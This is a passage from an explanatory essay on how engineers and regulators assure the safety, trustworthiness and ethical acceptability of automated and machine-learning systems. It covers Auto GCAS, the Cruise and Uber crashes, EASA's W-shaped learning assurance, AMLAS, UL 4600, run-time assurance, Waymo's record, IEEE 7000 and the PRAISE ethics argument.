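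The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list the requirements for an automatic collision-avoidance system on fighter aircraft in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because the system can only prevent them if pilots leave it on. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would turn off a system that kept taking the controls when they did.

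The designers therefore made Auto GCAS act only after a human pilot would have pulled up. A pilot who is low on purpose has normally begun to climb by then, so if nobody has acted, something is probably wrong. In the earlier example, suppose that waiting cuts false alarms to one in 100,000 safe flights and makes the detector miss one more danger in 100. A million flights would then produce 98 correct interventions and about ten unnecessary ones, so about 91% would be correct instead of 1%. Waiting also leaves a thinner margin above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, so the designers accepted that it would not prevent them all.

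Before the system entered service, testers made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries are typical and independent, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 560 would fail. That limit is far higher than one in a billion, but it is acceptable because a pilot whose recovery fails is usually no worse off than without the system. An unwanted recovery, for example close to another aircraft, could kill a pilot who was in no danger, which is a good reason to put "do no harm" first.

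Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied what made test pilots trust and accept the system. One factor was freedom from nuisance activations. Hobbs and Li mention a pilot in a study of such a system who thought a single mistake would probably make pilots switch it off. These findings fit the design, but they come from a case study of test pilots, whose job is to understand new systems. They are weaker evidence about a new squadron pilot who has only had a briefing.

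Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave these figures when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports. Hobbs and Li had already given the same figures in 2023, so the count may be out of date. It comes from the maker and its customers, and it doesn't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash. But in some cases there is little doubt that the system saved the pilot. In one, a student pilot had passed out and was diving towards the ground when the system began to pull the aircraft up. The US Navy also plans to put the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

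Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Hobbs and Li treat it as an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides something too complex to verify, in this case the pilot. Its single manoeuvre is easy to understand and predict, so pilots can base their trust on how the system works as well as on its record. Users of a neural network can seldom do this, so the success of Auto GCAS is only limited evidence that engineers could earn the same trust for a learned component.

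### Uses that are safe, trusted or ethical, but not all three

Hobbs and Li think it may be practically impossible to build an AI that is itself safe, trusted and ethical. They want engineers to aim for safe, trusted and ethical use instead. They hold that a use can have any one of these properties without the other two, though they don't give an example of each.

- **Safe only:** An airline installs cockpit cameras that reliably detect drowsy pilots and prevent accidents. It also secretly uses the recordings to decide whom to dismiss. The pilots find out and stop trusting the cameras.
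- **Trusted only:** Pilots swear by a landing aid and use it in fog. Its maker knows from tests that it fails in fog and has not told them.
- **Ethical only:** Volunteers test an experimental rescue aircraft after a full and honest briefing. It could save people whom nothing else can reach, but it is dangerous, and the crew don't rely on it for a moment.

The first example works only if harm means injury and damage. Assaad's workshop brief defines harm more broadly, to include psychological and economic harm. Under that definition, secret surveillance that led to people losing their jobs would make the cameras unsafe too. How much safety and ethics can differ therefore depends on which harms the definition includes.

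Hobbs and Li define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Assaad's brief defines it more narrowly, as confidence that a system is reliable when people use it as intended. The narrower definition is easier to turn into a requirement, since engineers can state the intended use and measure reliability within it. But it leaves out some of what matters in a cockpit. A pilot might be confident that Auto GCAS works and still be unwilling to let it take the controls in combat. Many of the worst cases of over-trust also happen outside the intended use, as with the pilots who use the landing aid in fog.

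In *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?*, Assaad notes that the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and Australia's framework for AI in government all promote trustworthy AI without defining trust. There is no legal duty to assure trustworthiness as there is for safety, so Assaad suggests that incentives might help, and points to the safety ratings for new cars in Australia and New Zealand. These are voluntary, but manufacturers compete for them. The comparison is encouraging, but cars can be rated on the same crash tests, and nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent test for trustworthiness.

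### How Cruise lost its California permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a regulator stops trusting a company. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. In *AI, or autonomous vehicles*, Assaad describes how one robotaxi then failed to stop for a fire engine, another drove into wet cement, and several lost their connections near a music festival. Cruise did not lose its permits over these incidents.

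On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop and had not told them about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from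 Cruise had pointed out what happened after the first stop. The state's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers in driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash exposed a fault that engineers could correct, and Cruise recalled its software. The second problem was harder to fix. A regulator sees only a small part of what a company's cars do and depends on the company for most other information, as the FAA depended on Boeing. If it cannot rely on the company to mention the most important fact about a crash, it has reason to doubt the company's other evidence, even when that evidence is sound.

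### What engineers can assure

Engineers know most about assuring trustworthiness. McDermott's *A Systems Engineering Process to address Trust in Computing Systems and AI* describes a tradition in computing that treats trust as one system's dependence on another, together with acceptance that the other is dependable. On this view machines can trust machines, which Assaad denies, and most of the work is showing that the system is reliable, available, safe and so on. An assurance case can support these claims with tests and analysis, but the claims don't establish that people will use the system well, or even leave it switched on.

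People's trust would make a bad target, although it is easy to ask about and a European survey of aviation staff has done so. A company that had to show high trust could raise it by changing how a system presents its advice, without making the advice any better. Lee and See cite studies in which people trusted websites more because of their cool colours and balanced layout, and others in which pilots tended to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

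The match between trust and capability is what matters for safety, and researchers can measure it through behaviour. They could put pilots in a simulator, make the landing aid's guidance wrong on some approaches, and count how often the pilots follow it. With invented results:

| Pilots | Follow correct guidance | Follow wrong guidance | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 100% | Over-trust |
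| Group B | 10% | 0% | Under-trust |
| Group C | 50% | 50% | Trust unrelated to whether the aid is right |
| Group D | 98% | 2% | Well-calibrated trust |

Everyday flying would not reveal the difference between groups A and D. If the aid is wrong once in 10,000 approaches, group A follows it every time and group D about 98% of the time, so group A's over-trusting pilots would look slightly better. The pilots would not learn from experience either, because someone who flies 300 approaches a year would meet an error about once in 33 years. A more reliable aid gives its users fewer chances to learn when not to trust it, so they would need practice with planted errors.

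Such a result would also go out of date. Wang (2025) and six co-authors reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights made from 2021 to 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They describe how both people's trust and the level of trust they need before relying on the aircraft varied with conditions. A claim that pilots' trust is well calibrated therefore has to specify the pilots, their amount of experience and the conditions, and somebody has to keep testing it.

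Designers can also make safety depend less on how well operators' trust is calibrated. Auto GCAS works without pilot action at the critical moment, provided that the pilot has left it on. If the landing aid stopped giving guidance when the sun was low, pilots would not have to remember that it performs badly then.

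## Assuring components that learn from data, from 2018

Engineers wrote every rule that Auto GCAS follows, which is partly why pilots can learn to predict it. A neural network that finds runways in photographs learns from examples instead of written rules. Developers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels closely enough. A network can have millions of weights, all set by the training program rather than by engineers.

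This removes much of the evidence normally used to assure aviation software. Under DO-178, developers trace each requirement to the code that meets it. For the landing aid, they can write "locate the runway's corners to within three pixels", but they can't write a requirement for every pattern of light and paint that might be a runway, and no particular line of code handles snow. The rules on test coverage also stop being useful. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, so processing one picture can run nearly all of it, whether or not the answer is right.

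A network's accuracy also depends on how closely the pictures it meets in use resemble those in training. Suppose that the landing aid is wrong on one approach in 100,000 to a bare runway but on one in 100 when there is snow, and that all the test flights took place in summer. The aid passes easily. A pilot in northern Finland then meets snow on one approach in five:

4/5 × 1/100,000 + 1/5 × 1/100 ≈ 1/500

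That error rate is 20 times the limit of one in 10,000 in the invented safety case, and the summer tests did not reveal it. Aviation Today (2021) reports that EASA described this as the main challenge: developers have to guarantee that a network trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on data outside that sample.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed her bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, was a Volvo travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the driving system classified her from the moment its radar first detected her:

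| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
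| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It also predicted that any vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

According to the NTSB, Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the brakes took 1.4 seconds to build up to it. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was still about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction even then would probably have saved her.

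With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency and, as designed, waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning during the delay. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits, and the designers had not allowed hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit her at 39 mph.

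Machine learning explains only part of the crash. Engineers should expect misclassification, a typical fault of software that learns to recognise objects. But people chose to discard the tracking history and delay braking, and reviewers could have questioned both decisions by reading the design. Uber reversed both afterwards.

The system's designers relied on the operator in emergencies. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react.

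It also blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. By the day of the crash its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, which shows how little many uneventful trips can reveal about a rare situation.

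### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's answer to the missing requirements and code is learning assurance, in which developers collect evidence about the data and the training instead. Traditional development follows a V: engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's first joint project with Daedalean, the landing aid's maker, added a second V for the data and training, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. The result looks like a W:

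| Step | For the landing aid |
|---|---|
| Requirements | State the accuracy needed and the conditions of use |
| Data management | Collect pictures that cover those conditions, check the labels, keep the test pictures separate |
| Training | Choose a network design and record every setting |
| Learning verification | Measure accuracy on the test pictures, condition by condition |
| Implementation | Convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer |
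| Verification of the converted network | Check that it still gives the right answers there |
| Final verification | Test the whole aid against the original requirements |

The first V ends with a trained network, and the second turns it into part of an aircraft. They are separate because training usually happens on powerful computers on the ground. A joint report by EASA and Daedalean, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), points out that everything in the training environment, including the hardware, can influence the result. The aircraft's computer may round the weights to fewer digits, and that small change could shift the network's estimate of where a runway's corner is. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) therefore proposes a definition of what it means for the converted network to keep the behaviour of the trained one.

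Covering the conditions of use takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers divide them into five times of day, six kinds of weather, ten bands of altitude and four runway surfaces, which makes 1,200 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the network is wrong no more than once in 100 approaches in every combination, they need 300 error-free approaches for each, or 360,000 in all. A limit of one in 10,000 would take 36 million. Even then, any condition missing from the list would go untested. Engineers can reduce the number of approaches by arguing that some combinations resemble each other, but they need evidence for that.

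Some tasks are much easier to check. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies an extended version of the W to a network that advises how to avoid another aircraft. In each situation s, the system picks the advisory a with the highest score Q:

best advisory = arg maxₐ Q(s, a)

Existing collision avoidance systems store such scores in large tables. Engineers can compare a network with the table entry by entry and use the table wherever the two differ, but they have no table of right answers for pictures of runways.

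According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025), critics accept the general process but say that developers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment, and others not at all. The W-shaped process organises the evidence well, but it doesn't supply a failure rate that engineers could put in a fault tree, and there is no broadly accepted method for calculating one. A US study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

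### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

Evidence about data and training still has to support a claim about safety. In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building that part of a safety case, Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a fragment of argument in Goal Structuring Notation. For a car's pedestrian detector, they might go like this:

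1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from a hazard of the whole car, such as hitting someone who is crossing the road, and decide what the detector has to contribute to preventing it.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into measurable targets, for example finding 999 people in 1,000 at 60 metres, and list the variations it must cope with, such as darkness, or people pushing bicycles.
3. **Data.** They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A million pictures of people on crosswalks would fail on completeness.
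4. **Learning.** They train the model and justify their choices.
5. **Verification.** They test it on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They show that the car stays safe when it uses the detector, including when the detector is wrong.

At the last stage of AMLAS, a reviewer of Uber's software could have asked what happens if the classification changes every half second. But AMLAS takes the hazards of the whole car as given, so if nobody has thought of people crossing away from crosswalks, a team can complete all six stages and produce a convincing argument about the wrong requirement.

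York's companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE, 2022), therefore covers the whole vehicle. Engineers describe the conditions it will operate in, look for hazardous scenarios there, and define how it should behave to stay safe. They must also state what it will do outside those conditions. AMLAS then supplies the safety argument for any learned component in the vehicle.

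UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of subjects for developers to address. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues note in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that these range "from bug guts on camera lenses" to whether the learning algorithm is suitable. An independent assessor judges, without a set pass mark, whether the argument and evidence are good enough.

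UL 4600 also has companies measure whether the assumptions in the safety case hold once the vehicles are on the road. If the case assumes that a car misreads a road closure once in a million miles, but cars do so ten times as often, the company has to revisit the argument even if nobody has been hurt. This seems to be the standard's most valuable feature, because developers can predict so few of the mistakes a learned component will make. As with other safety cases, there is still no evidence that vehicles developed with any of these methods have fewer accidents.

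### Run-time assurance

Engineers who can't verify a network can try run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks the network as Auto GCAS checks the pilot. If the network is about to break a safety limit, a switch hands control to a simple backup.

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain that where a failure could be catastrophic, this lets engineers develop the complex component only to level C if they develop the monitor, switch and backup to level A, the strictest. The monitor must detect every dangerous failure of the component in all operating conditions, and no failure of the component may disable the monitor. Separate hardware could meet the second condition. Fenn and colleagues are unsure that a network can reach even level C, or that any monitor can catch all its failures.

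The required catch rate is very high. Suppose that a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the limit is one catastrophe in a billion. The monitor may then miss only one error in 100,000:

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 300,000 realistic network errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all.

They must also decide what the monitor should check. It could check whether a picture resembles those in training, but many such monitors are also learned from data, so they raise the same assurance problem. It could check whether the network's answer is plausible, although that is hard to define without using the picture. It could instead use independent information. For example, the landing aid's monitor could calculate the sun's position from the time and place, and withdraw the guidance on any approach into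 a low sun. This would be easy to verify, but it only helps with conditions engineers already know to be dangerous.

The Volvo in Tempe came with something close to such a monitor, an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off while it was driving the car. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real figures might have been worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, and left the emergency braking on.

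Run-time assurance works best when one simple action is nearly always safe. An F-16 about to hit the ground should roll level and pull up. A landing aid can switch itself off if the pilot is ready to land by eye. A car in heavy traffic may have no such action, since braking hard can cause a rear-end collision.

### The unfinished standard: ARP6983/ED-324

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write an aviation standard for machine learning. Their existing standards assume that people design software so that other people can understand it and trace it to its requirements. The resulting standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gives the committee's view that machine learning breaks both assumptions. It addresses this with a W-shaped process and leaves the standards for whole aircraft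 unchanged.

The 2025 draft applied to aircraft with or without a crew, and to air traffic systems on the ground. It covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The committee left reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for a second edition. The draft also excluded security, human factors, and any component that needs a level stricter than C.

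Under these limits, the draft would not cover the landing aid's network, because EASA assumes in its example that the aid could contribute to "Hazardous" failures, which normally require level B. Engineers might get round this with a verified monitor, if the monitor justified developing the network to level C. The omission of human factors is harder to get round, because the aid's safety case depends on pilots noticing its errors.

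A cautious first edition is sensible because nobody has long experience with these components. But in its slides the committee also calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is true of a network only after someone has analysed the system around it and set the right thresholds. The draft requires such an analysis, though Uber's crash shows how easily a company can neglect it.

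The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025. A public consultation, announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), followed that August, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still listed the standard as under development. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December. Reports on human factors and security had the same target, and reports on reinforcement learning and worked examples were due in June 2027.

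### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most evidence from actual use. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes involving injury than comparable human drivers. Human drivers would have had well over a hundred such crashes over that distance, so luck can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The comparison depends on which drivers Waymo chose as comparable.

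Deaths are much rarer. Americans had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Over Waymo's distance, human drivers at that rate would cause:

270,000,000 × 1.2/100,000,000 ≈ 3.2 deaths

So few deaths are expected that the result depends largely on chance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death about 17% of the time, and a fleet half as deadly would have three or more about 22% of the time. A record with no deaths would be fairly good evidence that the cars were no worse than people, but even this assumes that the national average is a fair comparison. That average includes fast rural roads, where deaths are more common than on the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

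In November 2026 several Waymo cars entered a freeway that was closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

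None of this would show up in a count of crashes. A closed freeway with workers on it is a hazard even if every car misses them, and a good record on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars would handle it. Waymo's crash figures are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people in the conditions they usually meet. To judge rare conditions long before there are enough deaths to count, a regulator needs reports of near misses and of rules the cars have broken.

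### Experts who disagree about novel aircraft

When there is little statistical data, someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough. McCormick and colleagues, four of whom work at NASA, examined how far such judgement can be trusted for novel aircraft such as electric air taxis. They argue from past accidents and their own experience, and did not survey experts or measure how often experts disagree.

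Their main example is a "heated debate" about software whose failure could be catastrophic. Some experts insist that a rigorous process like DO-178's is not enough and want a second, differently designed system as a backup. Others answer that a backup is expensive, has uncertain benefits and adds new ways to fail. Each side has evidence. Developers do make mistakes that a process misses, but separately written programs tend to fail on the same cases, and in several accidents the fault was in the logic that managed the redundant systems. Experts also draw on company records that they can't show each other, so neither side can fully check the other's reasons.

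Novelty makes this worse because expertise comes largely from experience. Aircraft engineers knew a great deal about fuel, but they learned only from an accident that ice in fuel causes serious trouble within a particular "sticky" range of temperatures. McCormick and colleagues think AI could be the most dangerous technology ever to enter American airspace if engineers use it for whatever they can't work out themselves.

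Natasha Neogi, who co-wrote the paper, later sat on an expert panel that rejected the idea that AI is inherently unsafe, according to the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe Concludes Aviation Experts* (2025). The panel's position is compatible with the paper's, because a learned component may be safe before anyone has good grounds for saying so.

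Giving experts a scoring system does not solve the problem. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) uses one to rank the results of a hazard analysis for air taxis but acknowledges that the experts' scores remain subjective and may change over time. Agreement among experts is also weak evidence if they all learned from the same conventional aircraft.

A regulator can still make good use of experts by asking what assumptions led to their verdicts, then testing the assumptions they disagree on. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to how pilots respond to failures. Analysts have often relied on long experience of what airliner crews do, but for an air taxi with unfamiliar controls they need new evidence, such as simulator trials. The industry has no agreed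 guide to how much evidence is enough.

McCormick and colleagues also recommend trying new technology first where mistakes would do little harm. For example, an uncrewed crop-spraying aircraft can fly over a field that its operators keep clear of people, so that if the experts have missed something, the aircraft crashes into the crops.

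## Ethical acceptability as an assurance claim, from 2019

Since about 2019, some safety engineers and philosophers have tried to show that systems are ethically acceptable in the same way engineers show that they are safe, with a claim, an argument and evidence that other people can check. The ethical questions include some that a safety argument can leave unanswered. For example, a robotaxi company could prove that its cars seldom hurt anyone without showing what happens to the city's taxi drivers, or who can watch the video the cars record of everyone they pass.

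Public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). These sets overlap heavily. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues found 11 recurring principles, as *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) notes. Transparency was the most common, and others included fairness, privacy and avoiding harm.

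A principle such as "be fair" doesn't specify what an engineer should build or what a tester should measure. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, cite findings that 75% of ethical frameworks contained only general principles with very little detail, and that more than 80% had little or nothing on practical use. The critic Luke Munn calls such principles meaningless because their key terms are vague, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them.

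### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7000, a standard that describes a process for turning people's values into requirements. A project team first works out how the system will operate and whom it could affect, including people who never use it. The team then asks these people, or others who can speak for them, what good and harm might follow. The questions come from several ethical traditions. One concerns the system's consequences, another its effect on people's character, and a third the duties they would want everyone to respect.

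The team groups the answers into values and ranks them, and the organisation's leaders approve the ranking. Engineers then turn each value into requirements. An invented example for a robotaxi might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy of people in the street |
| Ethical requirement | The company keeps no pictures that identify passers-by, unless it needs them to investigate a crash |
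| System requirement | The car blurs faces and number plates before storing a picture |
| Test | Inspectors can recognise someone in at most 10 of 10,000 stored pictures |

An engineer can trace the blurring back to the passers-by who wanted it, much as developers under DO-178 trace code back to requirements. This answers the complaint that nobody can test a principle. But the team can't use the standard to decide whether 10 pictures in 10,000 is few enough, or whether privacy should rank above a clear record of near misses. A company could therefore follow every step and still set itself easy requirements.

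### PRAISE, the York pattern

Requirements like these deal with one value at a time. Porter and colleagues, at the University of York, wanted a single argument about whether using a system is acceptable overall. Their template, PRAISE (from "principles-based ethics assurance"), uses the same diagrams as York's safety cases. Its top claim is that the use of the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and in its intended context.

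Here, "ethically acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. The idea comes from social contract theory, particularly the work of the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. People may still object, but the system is unacceptable only if an objection is reasonable given that everyone else has interests too.

The argument uses four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for medicine in 1979: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Porter and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

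In the **benefit argument**, the company lists who gains from the service and how. For each benefit, it needs evidence of how likely it is and how much it matters to that group, and it has to keep checking that the benefit continues. A promise of cleaner air, for example, would need air quality measurements. Safety regulators seldom ask a company to show that its product is worth having, so this requirement is stricter than it sounds.

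The **harm argument** does the same for hazards. Porter and colleagues treat safety as part of ethics, so this argument covers injuries as well as anxiety, loss of privacy, lost income and bias, such as when the car's software detects some groups of pedestrians less well than others.

In the autonomy argument, the company makes five claims about the people closest to the system. The robotaxi does not unduly push them into behaviour they would not choose, and it does not deceive them. It responds to what they think matters. For example, a woman travelling alone at night might not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party. People can give or refuse informed consent, or a regulator they trust can do so for them. Finally, they can physically stop the car or get out of its way if it goes wrong.

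Each argument produces a table, and together the tables might include entries like these:

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier, perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | Little say over who shares the car |
| Pedestrians and residents | Cleaner air, perhaps safer streets | Injury, being filmed | They never agreed to the service |
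| Taxi drivers | None obvious | Lost income | They share the road with cars they did not choose |
| Manufacturer and operator | Profit | Lawsuits, damaged reputation | Not assessed |

**Transparency** supports all of this. The company has to explain how the car works and how people made decisions about it. The information has to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear, four tests that come from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation.

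The tables are the input to the **justice argument**, which has three steps. In the first, the company looks for combinations that would be wrong whatever the total benefit. No group may bear only risk, no group may bear risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, and nobody at risk may lose too much control. The taxi drivers would bear only risk, so the company would have to offer them something, such as retraining or a different job. Porter and colleagues assume that the company should not run the service as planned if it cannot remove such a problem.

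The second step is to check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. For example, the cars might be hard for disabled people to use, or low-income residents might have to go further to find affordable transport. The third is a discussion among specialists and the people affected, or representatives they trust. They repeatedly compare their judgements about particular cases with ethical principles and facts about cost, law and engineering, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Rawls called the end point of such reasoning reflective equilibrium. In the robotaxi example, the residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse.

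The pattern answers two of Munn's complaints. It defines its terms, and its harm argument has a place for the detailed work that Munn prefers to principles, such as checking where training data came from. On enforcement, Porter and colleagues can only say that companies will find ethics harder to ignore as regulators take it up.

### A telephone agent in the NHS

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes the first use of PRAISE on a real system, Dora. Dora is an automated voice agent that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), for example after cataract surgery, and works out whether they need to speak to a clinician. Of 742 patients who completed a call, 60% no longer needed an appointment. In a separate study, Dora identified 94% of the patients an eye specialist was concerned about.

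The team worked through the argument in four workshops. They found good evidence that patients benefit, for instance by avoiding a journey. The effect on clinicians was less clear. Dora could spare them routine calls, but it could also leave them with only the difficult cases and deprive trainees of practice. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little say, yet they might be blamed for its mistakes. They also can't supervise every call, because Dora can phone 80 patients at once.

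The workshops led to proposals that hospitals let patients choose a human caller, make clear who is responsible for mistakes, and spend some of the savings on staff and on patients who need more support. These proposals are sensible, and an ordinary safety analysis would probably have missed some of them. But no second team assessed the same system with a different method, so the case can't show how much PRAISE added beyond what careful discussion alone would have produced.

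Kaas and colleagues found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, assuming that the limits on clinicians' and patients' autonomy were not "undue". They did not settle whether the limits were undue, which was the hardest question in the case.

### Choosing a fleet for a city

McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, apply the same argument to an earlier decision, when a city is still choosing what to buy. Their city is imaginary. It has 50 diesel buses that provide about 250,000 passenger-kilometres a day (one passenger travelling one kilometre is one passenger-kilometre). The council wants cleaner air and plans to replace the buses with electric vehicles that drive themselves. Its planners compare three fleets:

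| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-seat cars | 250 | 125 | 0 |
| Four-seat cars | 250 | 125 | 0 |
| Buses | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Eight-seat shuttles | 0 | 0 | 175 |
| Safety rank | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Carbon dioxide per day, including manufacture | 11,250 kg | 21,750 kg | 11,500 kg |

The carbon figures are each vehicle's grams per kilometre divided by the number of people it carries. A bus accounts for 3,000 grams per kilometre and carries 20 people on average, which gives 150 grams per passenger-kilometre. A shuttle accounts for 230 grams and carries five people, which gives 46. The planners use 45 for both sizes of car, although the two-seater's own figures, 60 grams and 1.5 people, give 40. This error doesn't change how the vehicles rank.

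The safety ranking is less reliable because it uses scores like those that Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, gives to new cars. These mostly measure how bad a collision would be, not how often one would happen. A bus gets 18% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and a shuttle gets 73%. But at the assumed occupancies, Fleet A's cars would need to drive at least 125,000 kilometres a day to carry everyone, compared with at most 105,000 for Fleet B and 50,000 for Fleet C. People crossing the road would therefore meet fewer vehicles with Fleet B than with Fleet A, and might be safer despite the buses' low score.

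The planners then judge how each fleet would change life for five groups of users. McDermid and colleagues use plus and minus signs, which the next table turns into numbers from −2 (much worse than today's buses) to +2 (much better). The first number in each cell is for the availability of transport and the second for people's control over how they travel:

| Group | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
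|---|---|---|---|
| People travelling alone | +2, +2 | +1, +1 | 0, −1 |
| Large families | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |
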